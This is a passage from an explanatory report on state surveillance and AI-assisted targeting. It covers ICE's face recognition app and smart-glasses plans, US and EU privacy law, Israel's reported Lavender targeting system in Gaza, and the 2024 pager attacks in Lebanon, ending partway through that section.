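During one immigration raid, officers scanned a detained woman and the app returned two different names, both incorrect, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has nevertheless called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. LawHelpNY, a legal information service, warns that ICE has said it will trust the app even over a birth certificate showing US citizenship. An officer who followed that policy would not be providing useful human review, since nothing the person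 produced could change the result.

WIRED reported that Mobile Fortify cannot verify who someone is, according to beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Verification compares a face with the stored picture of one named person, as ICE's check-in app does with a selfie. Mobile Fortify instead searches for an unknown face among millions of others, which creates far more chances for error.

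Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people's pictures with probability *p*, and the database holds *N* pictures. For someone who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a billion and *N* is 200 million, that chance is about 18%. With the 180,000 pictures in the British laboratory test, the same software would produce a false match in about one search in 5,600. To bring the chance down to 1% with 200 million pictures, *p* would have to be about one in 20 billion.

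This calculation assumes that every comparison is independent. Most Americans with a passport or driving licence may well be in the database, where their own picture should score highest. People with no picture on file are most at risk of a false match. One woman's case cannot establish how often the app fails.

### Fifteen years on file

ICE does not let people decline a scan, according to a Department of Homeland Security document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The department keeps the photographs for 15 years, whether or not the person is a citizen. According to LawHelpNY, it keeps the photograph and a record of where the officer took it even if the app finds no match.

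The record of where a person was scanned could matter more than their name. If an officer scans people at a demonstration, the department will still be able to look up who attended long afterwards. A better algorithm could also identify faces that today's software fails to recognise. Some people have reportedly lost access to faster airport security checks after a scan, a small penalty that requires no arrest or court.

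More officers are gaining access to face recognition. In June 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give an app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had it. An officer who stops someone for a broken tail light could then also check their immigration status.

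The department is also connecting its records. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* says the department has planned a single search system for watch-listing, detention and removal. WIRED doubted that this would be easy, because the department's older face records are not all in compatible formats. Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026) reported in October that ICE has put 12 AI applications into use and is linking the data of its investigators and its deportation officers. Xinjiang's platform also depends on joining records that different offices once kept apart. Joining records makes it much easier to write a rule that flags people, although it does not flag anyone by itself.

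### Glasses for agents

Since Donald Trump's second term began, people have seen immigration agents wearing Meta's glasses during operations in at least six states. In Evanston, Illinois, Border Patrol agents filmed protesters with the glasses' recording lights on. Gioino notes that this may have broken Department of Homeland Security rules, which forbid agents to use personal devices to record people exercising their right to free speech, unless the agents have reasonable suspicion. Meta's glasses do not identify the people they film, but the department could later run face recognition on the footage.

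In April 2026 the department asked Congress for $7.5 million for technology to help it find, detain and remove people who are in the country unlawfully. Part of the money would pay for "operational prototypes of smart glasses" with biometric identification, and the rest would pay for analytic tools and data systems. The target date is September 2027. An official told 404 Media that ICE was exploring glasses that would work alongside Mobile Fortify.

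After the request became public, a department spokesperson told NewsNation that "no federal funds have been committed for any form of smart glasses". That is compatible with the budget document, because a request is not yet a commitment, and it does not mean that the department had dropped the idea. The spokesperson added that the department's research arm was constantly assessing what technology ICE needed.

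Some members of Congress learned of the plan from reporters. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, saw little problem, saying that people in the street have "no expectation of privacy". But ten Democratic senators asked the department to abandon the glasses. In their letter of 14 May, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), they warned that an officer could secretly scan thousands of faces a day and pick out journalists, activists or critics for detention.

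The senators cited two incidents to support this fear. An ICE officer in Portland, Maine, filmed a protester and told her that her details would go into a "domestic terrorist" database. In Minneapolis, an agent photographed a woman who was documenting ICE's activity, then recited her personal information, including her address. Both incidents show agents using identification to intimidate people who were watching them, a purpose unrelated to finding immigrants. Neither is evidence that the department has detained someone because a face scan exposed their politics.

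Glasses would also let agents scan more faces, since they would not have to stop and raise a phone for each scan. If 1,000 agents wore glasses and each scanned 1,000 faces a day, they would scan a million faces daily, ten times as many as the app had reportedly scanned in its first seven months.

*Even ICE Thinks Smart Glasses Are a Privacy Liability* (Pero, 2026) reports that an 18 August memo from ICE's acting director, David Venturella, barred employees from wearing Meta's glasses at work because they could "unintentionally capture, record or transmit sensitive information". The ban covers office staff as well as agents. *智能眼镜遭遇隐私困境* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the New York Times report, adds that ICE treats the glasses as body cameras and that the department said it had always prohibited personally owned ones.

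Pero reads the memo as a sign of distrust in Meta's handling of data rather than an objection to surveillance. This seems right, because Venturella's reason would not apply to glasses that sent their recordings only to the government. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ICE Warns Employees Against Meta Smart Glasses*, likewise reports the memo alongside the department's continuing plan for its own prototypes. The memo binds only ICE, while the agents in Evanston belonged to the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP.

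### What Congress did with the request

Congress was already fighting over immigration enforcement when it received the request. Federal agents had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, and the resulting dispute over ICE's funding shut the department down from 14 February to 30 April 2026. Gioino does not connect either death to face recognition.

In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27, with every Republican in favour, to approve a bill funding the department in fiscal 2027. It voted 33 to 28 against an amendment that would have stopped ICE collecting biometric information from citizens exercising their free speech rights, according to Legis1, a political news service. The amendment would have allowed the glasses but banned the use that the senators feared most. A separate bill to end all face recognition by ICE and CBP, and to delete the biometric data they had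 collected, had not left its committee by May.

The House bill also includes $70.5 million for a department-wide biometric data system, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Bill Summary*. That is more than nine times the request that covers the glasses, and the system is probably more important, because the glasses can identify only people whose records they can access. In its *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the committee recommended another $40 million for ordinary body cameras and told the department to publish rules on when officers must wear them. Those cameras can help the public hold officers to account, but their footage could also be used in face searches.

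Congress then postponed its decision on annual spending. Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that funds federal agencies until 11 December (Rego, 2026, *Trump signs stopgap bill to avoid shutdown*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* continues existing projects at 2026 rates, and such laws normally prevent agencies from starting new ones. The stopgap therefore neither granted nor rejected the department's request.

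A refusal might not stop the glasses. Smith (2026) reported in *Secure America Act Heads to Trump's Desk With ICE, CBP Funding* that Congress had separately given ICE and the Border Patrol three years of money through the Secure America Act, which covers border security technology. The department could look there for a few million dollars, although nobody has reported that it has done so.

### Getting the data without taking the device

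An officer can use a face scan to identify someone. To learn where that person has been or whom they have talked to, the government can demand or buy the data that companies hold from the person's phone, watch or glasses.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, sets different legal requirements for different kinds of customer data. An agency can use a subpoena, which often needs no judge, to get basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment. With a court order based on specific facts, it can also get further records about how someone used an account. Investigators generally need a warrant for the content of messages, and police would normally need one for the voice recordings that Meta stores. A judge issues a warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. ICE can also issue its own immigration subpoenas, but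 it has to ask a court to enforce them if a company refuses.

Buying location data lets agents avoid asking a judge for approval or a reluctant company for help. A weather app or a game may contain an advertising firm's code, which collects the phone's location and passes it on. Data brokers sell these records, usually labelled with an advertising number instead of a name. The number offers little protection, because the place where a phone is every night is probably its owner's home. A buyer can pick a mosque, a clinic or a union office and trace the phones that were there to their owners' homes.

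In 2023 the department's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought and used phone location data without following its privacy rules. At the June 2026 committee meeting, an amendment to stop the department's agencies from collecting and using commercial data on people in the United States failed 28 to 34.

Unlike an advertiser, the government can arrest people, which weakens the argument by supporters of these purchases that it should be able to buy what any advertiser can. Buying the data also lets the government skip the step at which a judge would ask why it wants the data, a step that exists because of what the state can do with it.

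### What the Supreme Court has settled

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, so its protection depends largely on what counts as one. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy in information they give to a company, such as their bank records or the numbers they dial. If courts had applied this "third-party doctrine" to stored phone location records, police could have obtained almost all of them without a warrant.

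*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception. Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone mast records with a court order that required less than probable cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that this was a search and that police generally need a warrant for such records. It limited the ruling to seven or more days of records. It did not rule on shorter periods, live tracking or "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a mast at a certain time. It also declined to question ordinary security cameras or collection for national security.

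*Chatrie*, the bank robbery case of June 2026, closed part of that gap. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the police had obtained only two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data, and that he had turned on the tracking himself. Six of the nine justices still ruled that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no such expectation of privacy.

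The Court sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was lawful. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* identifies the two requirements at issue, probable cause and particularity. A warrant must specify what the police may search, but most people whose phones a geofence warrant covers have done nothing suspicious. If judges accept such warrants, the police could use one to list the phones at a protest where somebody broke a window. Police will find it much harder to identify people from a location if judges reject these warrants.

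Neither case involved a purchase, and the wording of *Chatrie* supports arguments on both sides. The Court wrote that the police intruded on Chatrie's privacy when they "demand[ed]" his data, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), and an agency that buys data from a broker does not demand it. But the Court also recognised a "reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location", and those records reveal just as much when the government buys them. The second argument seems stronger, since a constitutional protection that the government could avoid by paying would not protect much. Until a court accepts that argument, agencies have room to keep buying location data.

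The rulings also do little to protect someone whose face an officer scans in the street, because they cover a stored history of a person's movements and a single scan captures one face in one public place. If thousands of glasses and cameras scanned the same person all day, the scans would begin to resemble the records in *Carpenter*, but the Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

### What Europe banned

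The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, restricts the scan itself. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban covers only uses that meet every part of that description.

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's own face does not count. "Real-time" covers both instant results and short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying the results. Publicly accessible spaces include streets, stations and shops, whoever owns them, but not prisons or border control points. Law enforcement means preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences,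 and protecting public security.

The Act allows three exceptions, and only where live identification is strictly necessary. The police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a person suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence under national law is at least four years. The list includes murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, but not illegal residence.

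Even then, the police may search only for the people they are targeting, within limits of time and place. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete everything. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output. These exceptions apply in a country only if it passes a law permitting them, and any country can choose stricter rules.

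These conditions address the decision link as well as interpretation, because a judge must approve the search beforehand and a person must weigh the result. One weakness is that the cameras must examine every passing face to find one kidnapped child in a crowd, so a city that prepares for the exceptions will own equipment that could search for anyone. A later government would have to change the law to use this equipment more widely, but it would already be in place.

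The ban also leaves out several common uses. Police may record a street and search the footage the next day. The Act treats this as high-risk and regulates it less strictly. The Act's preamble preserves the power of police and immigration officers to check the identity of a person in front of them. If that person refuses to give a name or cannot prove it, officers may search their databases without the special authorisation, provided other EU or national law allows it. A European version of Mobile Fortify could be legal on those terms.

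Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. If a police force used such a system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act would apply. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also does not apply to research and development before a system goes on the market or into use, so a company could build prototype glasses for a purpose that the police are not allowed to pursue. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

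In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. It left the ban on live face recognition in force but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those for biometrics, policing and border management, until 2 December 2027, the date given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The delay matters most for searches of recorded footage, which the ban doesn't cover. Until that date, European police who run these searches must obey data protection law, but not the Act's additional rules for high-risk systems.

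### One officer in two streets

In a hypothetical case, an immigration officer is standing at the edge of a square where 2,000 people are protesting. Her glasses can match every face in view with a government database, and she is looking for anyone who is in the country illegally.

If the square is in Chicago and she is wearing the glasses the department hopes to develop, she can probably scan the whole crowd. No federal law specifically forbids it, and the rule against filming protesters with personal devices would not cover employer-issued glasses. If the department applied its current policy for Mobile Fortify, nobody could refuse to be scanned, and the department would keep 2,000 photographs with their location for 15 years. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about two people would be misidentified.

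The glasses then flag a man as having a deportation order. The officer can stop and arrest him, and his birth certificate may not help him if the match is wrong. Criminal investigators who later want a week of his movements from his phone company will need a warrant under *Carpenter*, but they can try to buy the same information if a broker sells it.

If the square were in Lyon, scanning the crowd for criminal suspects would be illegal unless an exception applied. A judge could approve a search for one murder suspect, if French law provided for it, but the officer could not use that approval to check everyone else's immigration status. It is less certain whether the ban covers a search for illegal residents. If the country treats illegal residence as a crime, the search is law enforcement and the ban applies. If illegal residence is only an administrative matter, the ban may not apply, but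 the officer's agency would still have to justify the scan under data protection law, which has strict rules for biometric data.

The European officer could still ask one man for his papers. If he refused to identify himself, she might lawfully photograph him and search a database, much as her American counterpart does with a phone, so the European rules would mainly have protected the other 1,999 people.

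If she instead works for an intelligence service, her superiors may have classed the protest as a threat to national security. The AI Act does not apply in that case, provided the system is used only for national security. She would still be subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom the Moscow police found with face recognition after his peaceful solo protest on the metro. Russia had left the Convention system by then, and the court could not make its police stop.

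## Phone data and bombing targets in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers said their military used surveillance data to choose people to kill in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which scored residents for suspected membership of armed groups, and another called "Where's Daddy?", which signalled when a marked person was at a given place, often home. The air force then bombed the building. This was nearly the whole chain from surveillance to lethal force, with ordinary phones in place of AI wearables, but it was part of a war against an armed enemy.

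The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240. Most public knowledge of the two systems comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its sister publication, Local Call. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed the systems separately, using official statements, press reports, interviews and data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. It could not document when or where the military had used them.

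### From known militants to a score

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders. Staff checked the evidence of each commander's rank and found out where he lived and when he was there. After the October attack, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, too many to check in the old way, so the military turned to software.

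Lavender reportedly analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The military trained it on records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it then looked for people with similar records. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described such a "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used changes of address, the war would have made that feature almost useless, because on 13 October Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza.

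Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method suits cases where investigators have a list of people who belong to a group but no list of people who definitely don't. Let *x* be everything the software knows about a person, and let *c* be the share of all militants who are already on the list. In a standard version of the method,

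P(militant | *x*) = P(listed | *x*) / *c*

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain record are on the list. Someone with that record has a 60% chance of being a militant if the list contains half of all militants, but only a 33% chance if it contains 90% of them. The user therefore has to know what share of militants the list is missing, which is hard to find out for a secret organisation. The formula also assumes that the listed militants are a random sample of all militants. That seems unlikely, since an officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. Nobody outside the military knows how Lavender corrects for this, if it does.

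### One man on the list

An imagined case illustrates the reported process. A civil defence worker in Gaza City rescues people from collapsed buildings and has never fought for anyone. His phone used to belong to a member of Hamas, and he calls police officers and other rescuers all day. The officers named each of these circumstances as a known source of mistakes. One of them, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". In this example, the rescuer's score is 78.

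If officers attack people who score 80 or more on Monday, then run short of targets and lower the threshold to 75 on Tuesday, a man whose score falls between the two is added to the list without having done anything different. B. said this happened in practice because superiors kept shouting for more targets. When the threshold dropped, Lavender marked more police and civil defence staff.

An officer then reviews his name. For junior targets, the officers said, they only had to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman's name probably meant an error. They could do this by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human". The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake, such as the rescuer.

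The rescuer's name next goes into "Where's Daddy?", which tracks his phone. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people in a day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. At eight in the evening, the phone reaches the rescuer's home and an officer receives an alert.

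Before the strike, software estimates how many civilians are in the building. Green Social Thought, which republished the investigation in full, includes the officers' description of the method. The program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left:

expected civilians = pre-war residents × (1 − share who left)

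If ten people used to live in the rescuer's building and half the neighbourhood has left, the program counts five. But families who stayed were crowding together. If three families of five have moved in with the original ten, the building holds 25 people. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

In one case an officer described, the target came home at eight but moved elsewhere with his family before the bomb fell at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in the building. The officers said the military had also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, so nobody would learn if a target was actually a rescuer, or whether he had been there. IEMed (2025), an overview by a Mediterranean research institute, lists the lack of such checks among the concerns about Israel's targeting, because they could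 have improved how the military used the software.

### What 37,000 names and a 10% error rate imply

At its peak, Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, about one in 62 of Gaza's residents. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 of them were not militants. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each name would have taken more than 18 years.

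These are numbers of people marked, and it is not known how many of them were killed. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, including women and children. Even if all of the dead had been on the list, more than half the people on it would have survived that period.

The error rate also accounts for only a small part of the harm. Suppose the air force bombed 1,000 homes, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, the numbers one officer used as an illustration. It would kill 900 militants, 100 men marked by mistake and 10,000 other people. Perfect software would spare the 100 men and the 1,000 people living with them. The other 9,000 civilians would still die because they lived with men Lavender had identified correctly. Two officers said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. In this example, that rule and the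 choice to attack people at home caused far more deaths than the software's mistakes.

The 10% figure comes from a single check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred names and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to act on Lavender's output without examining the evidence behind it. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true error rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

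Other problems matter more than the size of the sample. A check made at one threshold does not measure the error rate among names added after officers lower it, and people with lower scores are probably innocent more often. The checkers also had to decide who counted as Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. If they counted a ministry clerk as a correct match, the error rate would look lower than it was.

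The check also did not cover what happened after Lavender had marked someone. B. said most mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the military bombed whoever was carrying it. A strike could therefore kill the wrong person even when Lavender had marked the right one. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inexact for targeted strikes because phones change hands and because neither cell tower records nor GPS can reliably place a phone in a particular home.

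One officer who defended the system argued that there was no time in war to investigate every junior fighter. B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a fair point about soldiers in October 2023, and no one has published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender. But B. also said the machine "did it coldly" and this made it easier. Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to help them, and the software seems to have made B. more willing to help.

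### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central claims. In a written reply to the Guardian, which had also published the officers' accounts, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on military operatives up to date, and said it was not a list of people whom the military may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

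The IDF also said that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and that this policy had not changed during the war. It said commanders must weigh the military advantage they expect from each strike against the expected civilian harm, with no fixed allowance for that harm, and must not attack if it would be excessive. It said it judges these decisions by what commanders knew before the strike, not by the results. It also said that the clear majority of its munitions are guided, that unguided bombs are standard in developed armies, and that its aircraft calculate a release point to drop them precisely. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by fighting from homes, hospitals and schools, and "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

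Some of this is compatible with the officers' accounts. Directives may require an independent examination even if an officer under pressure spends only 20 seconds listening to a voice, and the officers agreed that Hamas operates among civilians. The denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 lectured on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people made the final decision. The denial can be true only if the military has stopped using that tool or is using "identifies" and "predict" in a narrow sense.

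The two sides still disagree about whether Lavender's output amounted to a list of people to kill, how carefully people checked it, and whether the permitted number of civilian deaths was fixed in advance. The officers also disagree with each other about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One, called E., said it stopped after the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that officers received approval to rely on Lavender only about two weeks into the war. Others said it lasted longer. They agreed that by April 2024 the military had stopped generating such targets in large numbers, partly because of American pressure. By then the war had destroyed or damaged most homes and most people had fled, so matching a person to a house no longer worked well.

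*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. However, it concludes from the available evidence that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

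### A million calls an hour

Lavender needed data on a whole population, and later reporting revealed more about where Israel kept it. In August 2025, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200 had built a system to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls made each day in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit kept the recordings in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, after Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021. Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that the unit could collect up to a million calls an hour and had more than 200 million hours of audio by July 2025.

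A person listening for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 100,000 years to hear all of that. Fifty million people wearing microphones would produce four times as much in a single day. Wearables would add face-to-face conversations to the remote ones that phones record.

Intelligence officers reportedly used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza. They also used them to blackmail or detain people, or to justify a killing after the fact, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). The last use reverses the usual order, because an official with enough stored conversations can decide first and look for grounds later.

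On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft, whose terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, had therefore disabled some cloud and AI services to a unit within the ministry. The company reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's files, so it could not confirm what the recordings contained or whether they led to any strike.

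Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June 2026 and left those findings unchanged. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and said it had already opened a new channel for employees to report misuse. It still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft also disclosed that in the weeks after the October attack it gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

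A cloud company can cut off a state's access to its own surveillance data, which no phone owner in Gaza could do. The effect may have been brief, because Microsoft notes that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Google decided to keep location histories on users' phones, where it could not access them, whereas Microsoft closed an account whose owner could take the recordings elsewhere.

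### Earlier killings that relied on phones and apps

The United States had already been using phone metadata for years to find people to kill. In 2014 Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, said in a public debate, "We kill people based on metadata." He was talking about foreign targets, and added that the government did not use the phone records it collected on Americans this way. Earlier that year a former drone operator told The Intercept, an American news site, that the military often tracked a target's SIM card without confirming who had the phone. He said some Taliban leaders distributed their SIM cards at random to mislead the trackers. Civilians who lend a phone to a brother can unknowingly create the same risk of mistaken identity.

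The NSA had also tried scoring a population. Leaked slides described a programme called SKYNET, which applied machine learning to the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. No public evidence links a SKYNET score to a strike. The American campaign was also much slower than the one in Gaza, with outside counts of a little over 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018.

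A killing in Russia required much less data. On 10 July 2023 a gunman shot dead Stanislav Rzhitsky, a Russian naval officer, as he ran in a park in the southern city of Krasnodar. Rzhitsky had posted his runs publicly on Strava, an app that records exercise routes from a phone or watch. Ukrainian media had named him as the commander of a submarine that may have fired the missiles that killed more than 20 people in the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia a year earlier. Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the shooting without claiming responsibility.

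Rzhitsky had made his own location available on Strava, and anyone who opened his profile could have learned where he liked to run, though nobody has shown publicly that the killer used it. Following one known man this way takes little effort and doesn't require AI. Lavender, by contrast, produced tens of thousands of names that no analyst had picked out beforehand.

### From a war to a police force

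In an armed conflict, the law allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters without a trial, even in their homes, provided that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines fighters more narrowly than the IDF does, counting only members of an armed group whose continuous role is to fight. When in doubt, soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that a suspicion score reverses this presumption.

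A state dealing with its own citizens in peacetime must meet a much stricter standard. Police may kill intentionally only when necessary to protect a life, and suspects have a right to a trial. A government also has practical reasons to avoid air strikes at home. Its police can usually arrest suspects, and bombing apartment blocks would destroy its own taxpayers' homes and perhaps turn its soldiers against it. Israel's air force, by contrast, was attacking territory where Israeli police could not make arrests, during a war with an organisation that had just killed about 1,200 people.

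The legal boundary depends partly on whom the state calls a terrorist. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations and has detained people merely for belonging to banned groups. Chinese officials describe the detentions in Xinjiang as counterterrorism. A government that treated its opponents as an armed group could claim wartime powers over them, even if they were unarmed.

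The access and interpretation links would carry over most easily. A state can usually access its own phone networks more easily than a foreign territory's, and software that compares people with a list of militants could compare them with a list of protest organisers instead. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's residents, it flagged about 0.16% of those who were not militants. The same rate in a country of 50 million would put about 80,000 innocent people on a list, even if there were only 50 plotters to find.

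The decision link could also carry over to domestic policing. Human Rights Watch does not classify Lavender or "Where's Daddy?" as autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each attack and carries it out. A domestic ministry could keep the same formal safeguard by having officers decide on and make each arrest, while giving them the same 20 seconds per decision. It would need enough police to make the arrests, but not an air force or a device that could injure its owner.

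## Exploding pagers in Lebanon and a patent application for a poison implant

The Israeli military used phone signals to decide where to drop bombs in Gaza, but in the September 2024 attacks in Lebanon the explosives were inside the devices. Thousands of pagers, and a day later hundreds of two-way radios, blew up in the hands and pockets of people who had got them from Hezbollah, an Iran-backed armed group and political party. A device that people carry can therefore be a weapon, but only if someone has built it as one. The attacks did not involve AI, and neither did an earlier attempt by a man in Saudi Arabia to patent, in Germany, an implant that would track a person and could poison them.

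### The explosions of 17 and 18 September

Hezbollah and Israel had been fighting across the border since October 2023. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had warned members against using mobile phones because he feared that Israel was listening to their calls and tracking their movements. In February 2024 the group switched to simpler equipment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* (2024), an analysis by the Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany. Hezbollah ordered 5,000 new pagers, which Israeli intelligence had secretly produced with explosives inside. On 17 September Israel detonated the pagers remotely across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and it detonated the group's radios the next day. The explosions injured or killed many Hezbollah members.

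The pagers killed 12 people and injured nearly 3,000, though some early reports gave nine deaths. Two of the dead were children, a nine-year-old girl and an eleven-year-old boy (The Intercept, *Paging The Hague*, 2024). Sources disagree more about the casualties from the radios. *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (Giacomo, 2024) cites news reports of 20 dead and hundreds wounded, while later Lebanese figures give at least 30 dead and over 750 injured.

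The totals for both days also differ. UN experts reported at least 32 dead and 3,250 injured, including about 500 people with severe eye injuries, in a statement published by the UN human rights office on 19 September (OHCHR, 2024). In *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Security Council that at least 37 people had been killed and more than 3,400 injured in Lebanon alone. The Lebanese government later counted 42 dead. Nearly all of the difference between 32 and 42 comes from the second day.

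A more important disagreement is about who the victims were. Lebanon's government counted at least 12 civilians among the 42 dead, and its foreign minister said that most people carrying pagers were administrators, not fighters. An unnamed Hezbollah official said that injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action. Cohen and Shany assume that the great majority of the victims were fighters, but nobody has published a list of victims that would settle the question.

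The pagers killed about one in 250 of the people they hurt. According to the later Lebanese figures, the radios killed about one in 26. The pagers mostly maimed people, so they would have been unreliable for a state that wanted to be sure of killing a particular person.

### What Israel has said since

Israel at first declined to comment, and its president denied any involvement. On 11 November 2024, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed he had approved the attack, which DW's *Netanyahu says he approved Lebanon pager attacks* (2024) described as the first direct and explicit acknowledgement. He reportedly told his cabinet that senior defence officials had opposed it, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu’s office confirms Israel was behind devastating pager attacks on Hezbollah* (2024).

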